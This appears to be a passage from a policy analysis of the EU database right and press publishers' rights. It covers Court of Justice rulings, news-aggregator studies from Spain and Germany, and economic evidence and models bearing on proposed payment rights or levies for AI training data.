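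The right also complicates international projects. *Sharing Research Data and Intellectual Property Law* points out that it could cover a large download on a computer in Europe or South Korea but not the same download elsewhere. Plazi, a project that publishes descriptions of species, works under Swiss law mainly because it is based in Switzerland, but *Taxonomic information exchange and copyright* says the most relevant aspect of that choice is that Switzerland has no database right.

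Licence conditions on scientific data are easy to confuse with the database right. By 2001, for example, the protein database Swiss-Prot carried conditions that still applied after others had merged its data into their own databases. An American government data provider limited its use of Swiss-Prot to avoid passing those conditions on. An owner can impose such conditions without a database right, so repealing the right would not necessarily remove them.

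### Obtaining data and creating it

The Court of Justice dealt with the worst cases in four rulings on 9 November 2004. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, the bookmaker had shown the runners in each race on its website. The other three cases involved Fixtures Marketing, which licensed English and Scottish football fixtures abroad and had sued betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece.

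These rulings held that the cost of obtaining data counts towards the right, but the cost of creating it does not. *Open exchange of scientific knowledge and European copyright* explains that obtaining means finding material that already exists and collecting it in the database. Likewise, a maker can count the cost of monitoring the accuracy of material it has collected, but not the cost of checks it made while creating the material. The Horseracing Board had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so neither that work nor the checks that went with it qualified.

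If a cinema chain spends €90,000 a year deciding which films to show and when, and €2,000 putting the timetable online, only the €2,000 counts toward the substantial investment the right requires. For the Lyon firm, which spends €90,000 telephoning restaurants and €2,000 putting its directory online, the whole €92,000 counts. But the cinema chain might still qualify if it spent a little more on its website, because a German court has accepted an investment of €4,000 as substantial.

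The Court also ruled that whether a small extract is substantial depends on the maker's investment in it, not on its value to the person who took it. William Hill had taken the information its customers wanted most, but that did not help the Board's case.

The Court had largely adopted an idea from Dutch judges, who had refused to protect databases that a business produces as a by-product of something else. The rulings ended the Board's plans for its £100 million a year. They also left open whether recorded data is obtained or created. A car has a speed whether or not a sensor measures it, so the sensor's owner could claim to have obtained the figure rather than created it. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a similar argument from a motorway company about its toll data. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal recognised a right in data, such as goals and fouls, that observers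 recorded during football matches. Far more businesses record data with machines than publish fixture lists, so this gap could have become much larger than the one the Court had closed.

### Contracts and search engines

The 2004 rulings also had a side effect after *Ryanair v PR Aviation* held in 2015 that the directive's guarantees for users do not extend to unprotected databases. A football league that lost its right in 2004 can now forbid its subscribers to copy even a single fixture, which it could not do while it held the right.

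National courts may refuse to enforce such terms, as the Amsterdam appeal court did in 2016 in a dispute over an unprotected database. Lawmakers could solve the problem by extending the guarantees to users of every database, but they have not.

The Court at first interpreted the right broadly against search engines. In *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), the Dutch website GasPedaal passed each query on to several second-hand car sites and showed the combined results. Each answer contained only a few advertisements, but the Court found an infringement because users could search an entire car site through GasPedaal without visiting it, which deprived the site of income. It considered the service close to a parasitic competing product.

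In 2021, eight years later, the Court made harm to the maker's investment the main test. CV-Online, a Latvian job site, had sued Melons, whose search engine indexed job advertisements from several sites and linked to the originals. The Court held that reusing a substantial part of a database infringes the right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recouping its investment. National courts must also weigh that risk against the public interest in access to information and in new products built on it.

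Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Lyon firm spends €100,000 a year on its restaurant directory and earns €130,000 from advertising on its website. If a search engine copies the full entries and half the firm's visitors stop coming, its income falls to €65,000. That no longer covers its costs, so the firm should win its case. If a search engine instead shows only names and towns with a link, and the firm gets 10% more visitors, its income rises to €143,000. The firm should then lose, even if the engine indexed every entry. If an engine reduced the firm's visitors by 15%, its income would be €110,500, and it would still make a profit. The ruling does not clearly settle that case.

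The Commission's first proposal, in 1992, had been similar in spirit. Hugenholtz explains that it would have forbidden only "unfair" extraction for commercial purposes, but the final directive dropped that word. The Court has restored some of the idea, but its new test is hard to apply in advance. A search engine's operator cannot see the Lyon firm's accounts, so it cannot know how much harm would be too much. The outside experts who advised the Commission in 2022 considered writing a similar test into the directive, and warned that database makers who could not predict whether they had protection might stop publishing their data.

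### What lawmakers did with the evidence

The Commission's 2005 report set out four options and did not choose between them:

- repeal the whole directive and let member states return to their earlier laws;
- withdraw the database right but keep the common standard for copyright;
- amend the database right to make its scope clearer;
- change nothing.

Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, a summary of the Commission's report, records the Commission's view that either form of repeal would probably meet considerable resistance from the database industry. The Commission had surveyed only that industry. Three quarters of the respondents knew about the right, and 80% of those felt protected or well protected by it. EBLIDA (2006), commenting for libraries, called the directive a confusing law that ordinary citizens and non-specialist companies find difficult to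 follow. The Commission then left the law as it was.

In January 2017 the Commission's plans for the data economy included the option of giving producers of machine-generated data a new right over data that was non-personal or anonymised. This data producer's right was meant to make data easier to trade, whereas the database right was meant to encourage people to collect it. But it was unclear who should own the readings from a tractor, for example, since the manufacturer, the farmer and the supplier of the sensors all have a claim. Companies that the Commission consulted cared more about getting access to data than about owning it, and the Commission never proposed the right.

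The database right's record probably contributed to that decision. In 2018 the Commission doubted that it made economic sense to give control of data to whoever had taken the risk of investing in a database, and it wanted a thorough assessment before anyone turned the right into a form of data ownership.

According to Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018), the Commission's own contractors, Fisher and colleagues, went further that year. They wrote that the Commission "may want to consider abolition" because they had found evidence of problems and none of a positive effect. As a milder alternative, they suggested an EU regulation that would replace the national laws, require makers to register to get the right, and match the exceptions to those in copyright. Makers that did not register could not rely on unfair competition law instead. The Commission decided that even limited reform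 would be "largely disproportionate" because the right had limited potential and caused few problems.

Lawmakers have since narrowed the right through other legislation. Besides the exception in Article 4, the 2019 copyright directive contains a text and data mining exception for research organisations that rightholders cannot opt out of. An open data directive from the same year barred public bodies from using the right to prevent reuse that the directive allows, which dealt with disputes like the one over French genealogy records.

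Article 43 of the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, removed the right from data generated by a connected product or related service. A tractor manufacturer can no longer invoke it to stop a farmer from passing soil readings to another company. The Commission's expert advisers had also considered extending the right to all such data, or replacing it with a lighter protection against unfair uses. They found that the right did not yet seriously hinder the sharing of machine-generated data, but thought it might as the data grew more important, including for AI.

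Article 43 therefore did more to prevent a future problem than to solve an existing one. It was also a fairly easy correction, because few companies could be sure they had a right in such data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital law. It would merge several data laws into the Data Act but does not appear to change the database right.

### Why repeal is hard

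The companies that would lose from repeal know it, but most of the people who would gain don't. As an invented example, suppose repeal would cost 50 publishers €200,000 a year each and save five million users €4 a year each. The users would gain €20 million in total and the publishers would lose €10 million, but each publisher would have far more reason than each user to write to the Commission.

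Holders also have a legal argument against repeal, because Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. Removing the right from existing databases could therefore lead to claims for compensation. Lawmakers could avoid most of these claims by letting existing rights run out, so the Charter makes repeal slow but probably not impossible. If lawmakers granted no new rights or renewals after 2029, a database finished and published in December 2029 would be protected until the start of 2045.

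A legislature that repeals a settled right takes something from its holders, but a court can narrow a vague right without taking anything from anyone, at least in law. When the Court of Justice ruled against the Horseracing Board, the Board lost the business it had planned and received no compensation, because in the Court's interpretation its lists had never qualified for the right.

The remaining objection to abolishing the right is that national laws would diverge again. Fisher and colleagues thought abolition might be as daunting as the directive had been in 1996, since more countries would now have to change their laws. The EU might then need another law to harmonise the rules on parasitic copying that the right was meant to replace.

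This objection is weaker than it was in 2005. Britain, the largest country that had protected the labour of compiling a database, has left the EU. Ireland and Cyprus had a similar doctrine, but since 2009 the Court of Justice has applied the "intellectual creation" standard to copyright works generally, which would probably stop them from reviving it. Differences would return in unfair competition law, but that law already varies between countries. German courts seem to let a maker rely on it alongside the database right, while Dutch courts use it only where the right does not apply.

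Requiring database makers to register would be easier to introduce than repealing the right, because makers who valued the right could keep it. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids such formalities for copyright but not for the database right. If a right over AI training data counts as copyright, the EU could not make foreign authors register to get it.

### Review duties and expiry dates

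The directive required the Commission to review it every three years, which was supposed to guard against mistakes. The first report was due around the start of 2001, but the Commission published it in December 2005. It should have published nine reports by now, but it has completed two full evaluations and faced no penalty for the missing ones.

Reports delivered on time might not have led to better decisions, since one in 2001 would have found the number of European databases at its temporary peak. The larger weakness was that the right's survival did not depend on the findings, and it continued after the unfavourable report of 2005.

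A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, would have reversed that default. With a ten-year clause, the right would have ended in 2008 unless the Parliament and the Council had voted to keep it. Its supporters would have had to make the case for renewal with better evidence than a survey of satisfied owners. They might still have won, since an organised industry can lobby for renewal as well as against repeal.

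An expiry date could also discourage the investment the right is meant to encourage. If all protection ended in 2008, a publisher planning a database in 2006 could count on only two years of it. The clause should therefore stop new rights from arising and let existing ones run their full term, which would also avoid most of the problems under the Charter.

A sunset clause matters more for a levy on AI developers than it would have for the database right. The Court of Justice could correct the database right because terms such as "substantial investment" were open to interpretation. It would have much less room to interpret a law requiring developers to pay 1.25% of their European revenue, so lawmakers would have to correct a bad rate themselves. But a levy is easier to end, since payments can stop on a given date without taking existing property from anyone. Recipients would still object,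 and a fund that supports thousands of cultural projects might be as hard to close as the database right has been to repeal.

If a training-data right or levy began in 2033, lawmakers could set it to expire in 2043 and require an independent evaluation by 2040. That would give evaluators seven years of figures and lawmakers three years to decide. But if the evaluation were as overdue as the first report on the database right, it would appear after the new right or levy had expired. To prevent this, lawmakers should assign the evaluation to a body that can start it without the Commission.

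## Evidence from news publishers' rights and from studies of AI training rights

The database right may be an unusual case. Europe has since created another right for firms that invest in information, the press publishers' right, which lets newspapers charge online services for reusing their articles. It resembles the AI proposals more closely, because the companies expected to pay are few, large and mostly American. Its effects are also easier for economists to isolate, because in Spain the main service the law targeted closed on a known date.

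### Germany's free licence and Spain's closure

News aggregators such as Google News list headlines with short extracts and link to the full articles. Publishers complained that aggregators took readers away from their sites, while Google argued that it sent them readers. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) reports that Belgian newspapers won an appeal against Google in 2011 over its links to their articles, and soon afterwards asked Google to link to them again.

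Germany's law, which took effect on 1 August 2013, gave publishers a right over extracts that they could choose to license for free. In October 2014 Google began showing only short excerpts from publishers that would not waive payment. More than 200 publishers refused at first but soon gave in. Calzada and Gil compared German newspapers with French ones, which faced no such change. The holdouts as a group did not lose a significant number of visits, but the titles of Axel Springer, which had strongly supported the law, lost 7% of their daily visits in the two weeks they held out.

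According to *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021), Google got its free licence, but smaller German aggregators such as GMX and T-Online did not, and they cut back or closed their news services. The law therefore cost Google almost nothing and hurt some of its competitors. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Germany could not enforce the law because the government had never notified the Commission of the draft.

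Spain made the fee compulsory, so publishers could not waive it to gain an advantage over their rivals. Google News carried no advertising, and Google shut the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect.

Calzada and Gil followed 109 newspapers in Spain, Germany and France, again using the French ones to estimate what would have happened without the change. Visits to Spanish newspapers fell by 11%. Sports papers lost the most visits, and business papers had no significant loss. The later journal version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* puts the fall at 8% to 14%, and INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers to Media* (2020) reports that the newspapers' online advertising revenue also fell.

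Athey and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain. They matched each Google News user with someone who had never used the service but read the same kinds of news after it closed. If the two had the same tastes, any difference in their reading before the closure was due to Google News. The closure cut Google News users' news reading by about 20% and their page views on publishers' sites by 10%. Most of the loss was at small publishers, and total traffic to large ones did not change significantly.

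Both studies found nearly the same loss of visits using different data, so the loss is fairly well established. Microsoft, whose Bing News had also left Spain, supported the second study, which used data only from users of Microsoft products. But neither study measured newspapers' spending on reporting, which the right was supposed to protect.

Spain changed its law in November 2021 to let publishers negotiate individually, and Google News returned in June 2022.

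### Payment under pressure

The EU-wide right, in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, lasts two years from publication and does not cover links or very short extracts. France adopted it first, in July 2019, and Google again asked publishers for a free licence. Most agreed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google's services bring a newspaper visits worth €200,000 a year, while its articles are worth €20,000 a year to Google, which can always show another paper's. If the newspaper asks for €10,000 and Google drops it, the newspaper loses ten times as much as Google does. A right to refuse is therefore worth little to the newspaper unless someone prevents Google from dropping it.

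The French competition authority did roughly that. In April 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith and to keep displaying publishers' articles in the meantime. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying, and in 2022 accepted five-year commitments from the company. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of them, its fourth decision in four years, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2024). Soulier Avocats' *Related rights and press publishers* lists the breaches, which included withholding information publishers needed to judge Google's offers.

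Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had agreed to pay 121 French publishers $76 million over three years, an average of about $209,000 a year each. Le Monde was to receive $1.3 million a year and one local paper less than $14,000. The two fines together were more than ten times the value of that deal. In Germany, the collecting society Corint Media asked Google for €420 million for 2022 and accepted an interim €3.2 million a year in 2023.

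Italy gave its communications regulator the power to set the payment to news publishers when talks fail, and Meta challenged this. Advocate General Szpunar advised that states may support publishers in this way if they preserve freedom of contract (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar*, 2025). In May 2026 the Court confirmed that states can give publishers a right to fair remuneration, according to the Austrian business chamber WKO.

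### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada pursued the same goal without creating a property right. Under Australia's 2021 law, the government can designate a platform, which must then bargain with news businesses. If they can't agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 and restored it after the government amended the bill. Google and Facebook then signed deals reportedly worth about A$200 million a year, and the government never designated a platform. In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals.

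Canada's Online News Act followed in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective in exchange for an exemption, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

| Law | Could the platform avoid paying? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Yes, by shortening the extracts of publishers that refused a free licence | Google got a free licence |
| Spain, 2014 | Yes, by closing the service | Google News closed for seven and a half years |
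| France, 2019 | Not easily, once the competition authority intervened | Google paid |
| Australia, 2021 | Yes, by dropping news | Google and Meta paid, then Meta stopped |
| Canada, 2023 | Yes, by dropping news | Google paid and Meta dropped news |

Platforms stopped carrying news where it earned them little. Australia's government responded in December 2024 by announcing a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carry news, but could reduce by paying publishers. The levies that Mistral and Open Future propose would be similarly hard to avoid. Parliament's idea of requiring publishers' consent before a chatbot uses their articles is more like the Spanish law. A developer could comply by having its chatbot refuse questions about the news, and might well do so first in small countries.

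### Chatbot answers in *Like Company v Google*

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of November 2026 also applies the press publishers' right to chatbot answers, in a case based on a Hungarian publisher's complaint involving a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton.

He starts from the principle that the right protects the way an article is written and not the facts in it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026) gives two factors for deciding whether an answer infringes the right to control copying:

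- whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall;
- whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

On Schrepel's reading, either is enough. The separate right over making articles available to the public would be infringed only if such answers were systematic. Google would be liable if these uses were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

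If the chatbot says that someone wants to bring dolphins to the lake, and gives the name and the date, it has only repeated facts, so the publisher has no claim even if the reader now has no reason to open the article. If it reproduces most of the story in the reporter's phrasing, the publisher probably wins. Under this test, the publisher still bears part of the loss, because many readers want only the facts. An obvious way for developers to comply is to paraphrase more thoroughly. The database right would be stricter on this point, since it can cover bare facts.

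Szpunar thinks publishers would be in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, a competition scholar, objects that Szpunar had already undermined this argument by noting that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion, of which 18 have no source and none cites a competition authority.

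The French experience supports Schrepel's view. The Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had offered publishers no way to keep their articles out of its chatbot, then called Bard, without affecting how other Google services displayed them. Google added a separate setting in September 2023. The authority did not decide whether Bard had infringed the publishers' right, according to MediaLaws' *Google vs publishers*.

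### The Lausanne model

The fullest economic comparison of training rules is a study for Parliament by Peukert of the University of Lausanne. He models the value of AI to users as A = D × σ^2.88 × μ^0.5. D is the stock of existing work, σ is the share that developers may use, and μ is the supply of new work as a fraction of what is needed to replace work that has gone out of date, up to a maximum of 1.

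If the supply of new work falls to 80% of what is needed, A falls by about 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The total benefit to society depends on the square of A, so it falls by about 20%. If developers lose access to 2% of existing work, A falls by about 6%.

| Rule | Total yearly benefit in the US | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence, with a fee set by an authority | $98.8 billion | Payments restore all the lost new work |
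| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | Higher royalties raise prices, so people use AI less |
| Exception without payment | $79.8 billion | The supply of new work stays lower |
| Exception with opt-out, as in the EU now | $73.9 billion | New work stays lower and developers lose some existing work |

Peukert warns that these figures illustrate the model and are not policy advice. The gap between the first and third rules is 19%, which is close to what the model gives for a one-fifth fall in new work. That fall was measured on the photo site Unsplash, where uploads by photographers whose pictures the site had released for commercial AI research fell by about a fifth compared with other users. But photographers give their pictures to Unsplash for free, so the fall cannot reflect lost sales on the site. Some of them may have objected to the use, and a payment might not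 bring them back.

In the model, Peukert assumes that payment brings back new work, and takes the cost of that work from an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011. At that rate, restoring the lost work would cost $2.2 billion a year. If new work cost ten times as much, the total would be about $22 billion.

Peukert calls the royalty modest, but creators receive $2.2 billion and developers keep $2.3 billion, so it takes nearly half of what users pay. A levy of 1.25%, the middle of Mistral's range, would raise about $56 million on the same revenue, a fortieth of the royalty in the model. The industry has since grown considerably, so $2.2 billion would now be a smaller share of its revenue. Still, anyone who cites this study in support of a levy should check that the levy is large enough to have the modeled effect.

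Creators would have reason to prefer a licensing market. In the model, it leaves them $32.2 billion better off after costs, while the statutory licence leaves them only $3 million better off because the fee just covers the cost of the extra work. Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way* (2025) reports that neither AI companies nor copyright owners want a statutory licence. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025) adds that many artists object to their work being used in training even if they are paid, and a compulsory licence would take away their choice to refuse.

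### What other studies measured

Peukert's review covers three other studies of stock-photo platforms. One found 21% less new content on a platform that had used its contributors' material for training, while output on a comparison platform held steady. Another found about 20% fewer images made without AI after a platform began accepting AI-generated ones, so it measured competition from AI rather than the effect of training. The third found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a rival that banned it. Together they are decent evidence that AI can reduce the supply of human work, but none tested whether payment reverses the fall.

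The evidence on news traffic is more mixed. An early study compared the United States, where Google had begun placing AI-written summaries above its search results, with the EU, where it had not, and found that overall traffic to news sites stayed stable. When ChatGPT began including links in its answers, news sites got more visits, but readers looked at fewer pages on each one. These averages could hide large losses for some publishers, as averages did in Spain.

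In other work comparing countries, research output, patents and new ventures grew about 0.5% faster where copyright exceptions covered data analysis. This is a correlation, and Peukert says it is difficult to separate the law's effect from other differences between countries.

The European Parliament commissioned *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) from the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi. Its recommendations, which Munch (2025) summarises in *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright*, include harmonised opt-outs, more transparency and fair licensing. The study's proposed statutory payment could be a collective licence or a levy on AI outputs. Its argument is mainly that the text and data mining exception does not fit generative AI, so the study is not evidence of how creators or developers would respond to payment.

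### The €600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate is from *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026), which estimates that restricting commercial text and data mining would put €600 billion a year of Europe's gains from AI at risk. Google, the defendant in *Like Company*, commissioned the report with CCIA Europe, a technology trade association.

The total has four parts: €175 billion from slower adoption, €275 billion from weaker models, €90 billion from lost research and €60 billion from lost AI development. The first part is the cost of a one-year delay, but that length is an assumption, since nobody measured how long a copyright rule would delay adoption.

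For the second part, the report cites a complex-reasoning benchmark on which a model scored 0.51 when trained with text and data mining and 0.25 without it. That may be a fair measure of what a developer loses without the data. But a levy would leave the data available, and American developers could keep training at home under any rule that applied only to training in Europe. So the comparison is relevant mainly to a strict right to refuse that also covered models trained abroad.

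The estimate also depends on how much AI will raise productivity. The report's central figure is a net gain of 0.35% a year, while the lowest estimate it lists, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07%. With Acemoglu's figure, the first two parts would presumably shrink from €450 billion to about €90 billion. The report also presents Peukert's correlation between countries as evidence for keeping the exception, with less caution than he does.

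### Prices in the licensing market

Actual deals are better evidence of what developers will pay. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits. At $50 million a year, that would be about twice the annual amount Google agreed to pay 121 French publishers combined. News Corp has no press publishers' right in the United States, but it has ordinary copyright, a very large English-language archive and a record of filing lawsuits.

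Authors get much less. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book, half of what an AI developer would pay to train on it for three years. Most authors would welcome the money, but it would not pay for them to write another book.

In the image dataset that Peukert used to calibrate his model, about 7 rightholders in 10,000 had opted in to AI training and about 2 in 100 had opted out. Almost everyone did neither, so the default rule largely determines what developers can use. These rates may overstate how many people want to stay out of AI training, since nobody was offering to pay them.

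### Comparison with the database right

The evidence on the press publishers' right has the same main gap as the database record. The Spanish and German studies measured visits and advertising revenue, and the French record shows payments, but none of this shows whether newspapers hired more reporters. Economists studying AI training have a better starting point than the Commission had in 1992 because they have measured a fall in new work, but they still assume that money will reverse it.

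The press right differs from the database right in ways that matter for a forecast. It produced identifiable payments because the law targeted a few companies that a regulator could pursue, as an AI levy would. But in France, securing those payments took a determined competition authority as well as the right.

Mistakes in news publishers' rights were also easier to correct. Spain dropped its compulsory fee within seven years, whereas the EU has kept the database right for three decades. Everyone could see that Google News had closed, and economists could measure the loss, but nobody can observe a database that someone decided not to build. An AI training right that made a popular chatbot unavailable would probably be amended quickly, while one that slowly discouraged small developers might last for a long time.

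The third difference is how the idea spread. Within six years it went from one member state to the whole EU. Australia and Canada adopted its goal but chose bargaining laws instead of the European property right. Other countries that want to make AI developers pay may likewise use taxes or competition law.

Most database makers told the Commission that they were satisfied with the database right, whereas press publishers, who have received money under their own right, want more. News Media Europe's *Call for Evidence on the review of the Copyright* (2026) argues that publishers must regain control of their content. This is lobbying, but it suggests that a payment right may not end the dispute.

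The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive and has promised to examine how far the press right has helped publishers license their content and get paid. The Brussels Times' *Generative AI and piracy reshape EU copyright debate in new review* reports that an external study and a survey will support the review. A survey of publishers would repeat the weakness of the 2005 evaluation. Because France adopted the right in 2019 and Poland only in 2024, the Commission could instead compare how many journalists similar newspapers in the two countries employed over those years. It would also need the amounts that Google and others paid each publisher, which are mostly confidential.

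A lottery like the one suggested for Mistral's fund could test the central assumption that paying for AI training encourages people to contribute more work. A stock-photo site could run the test within a year or two by paying a random half of its contributors whenever a developer trains on their pictures. If the paid half uploaded more, and the extra pictures were worth more than the payments, Peukert's case for a statutory licence would be much stronger. If both halves uploaded the same amount, fairness would be the only remaining argument for payment.
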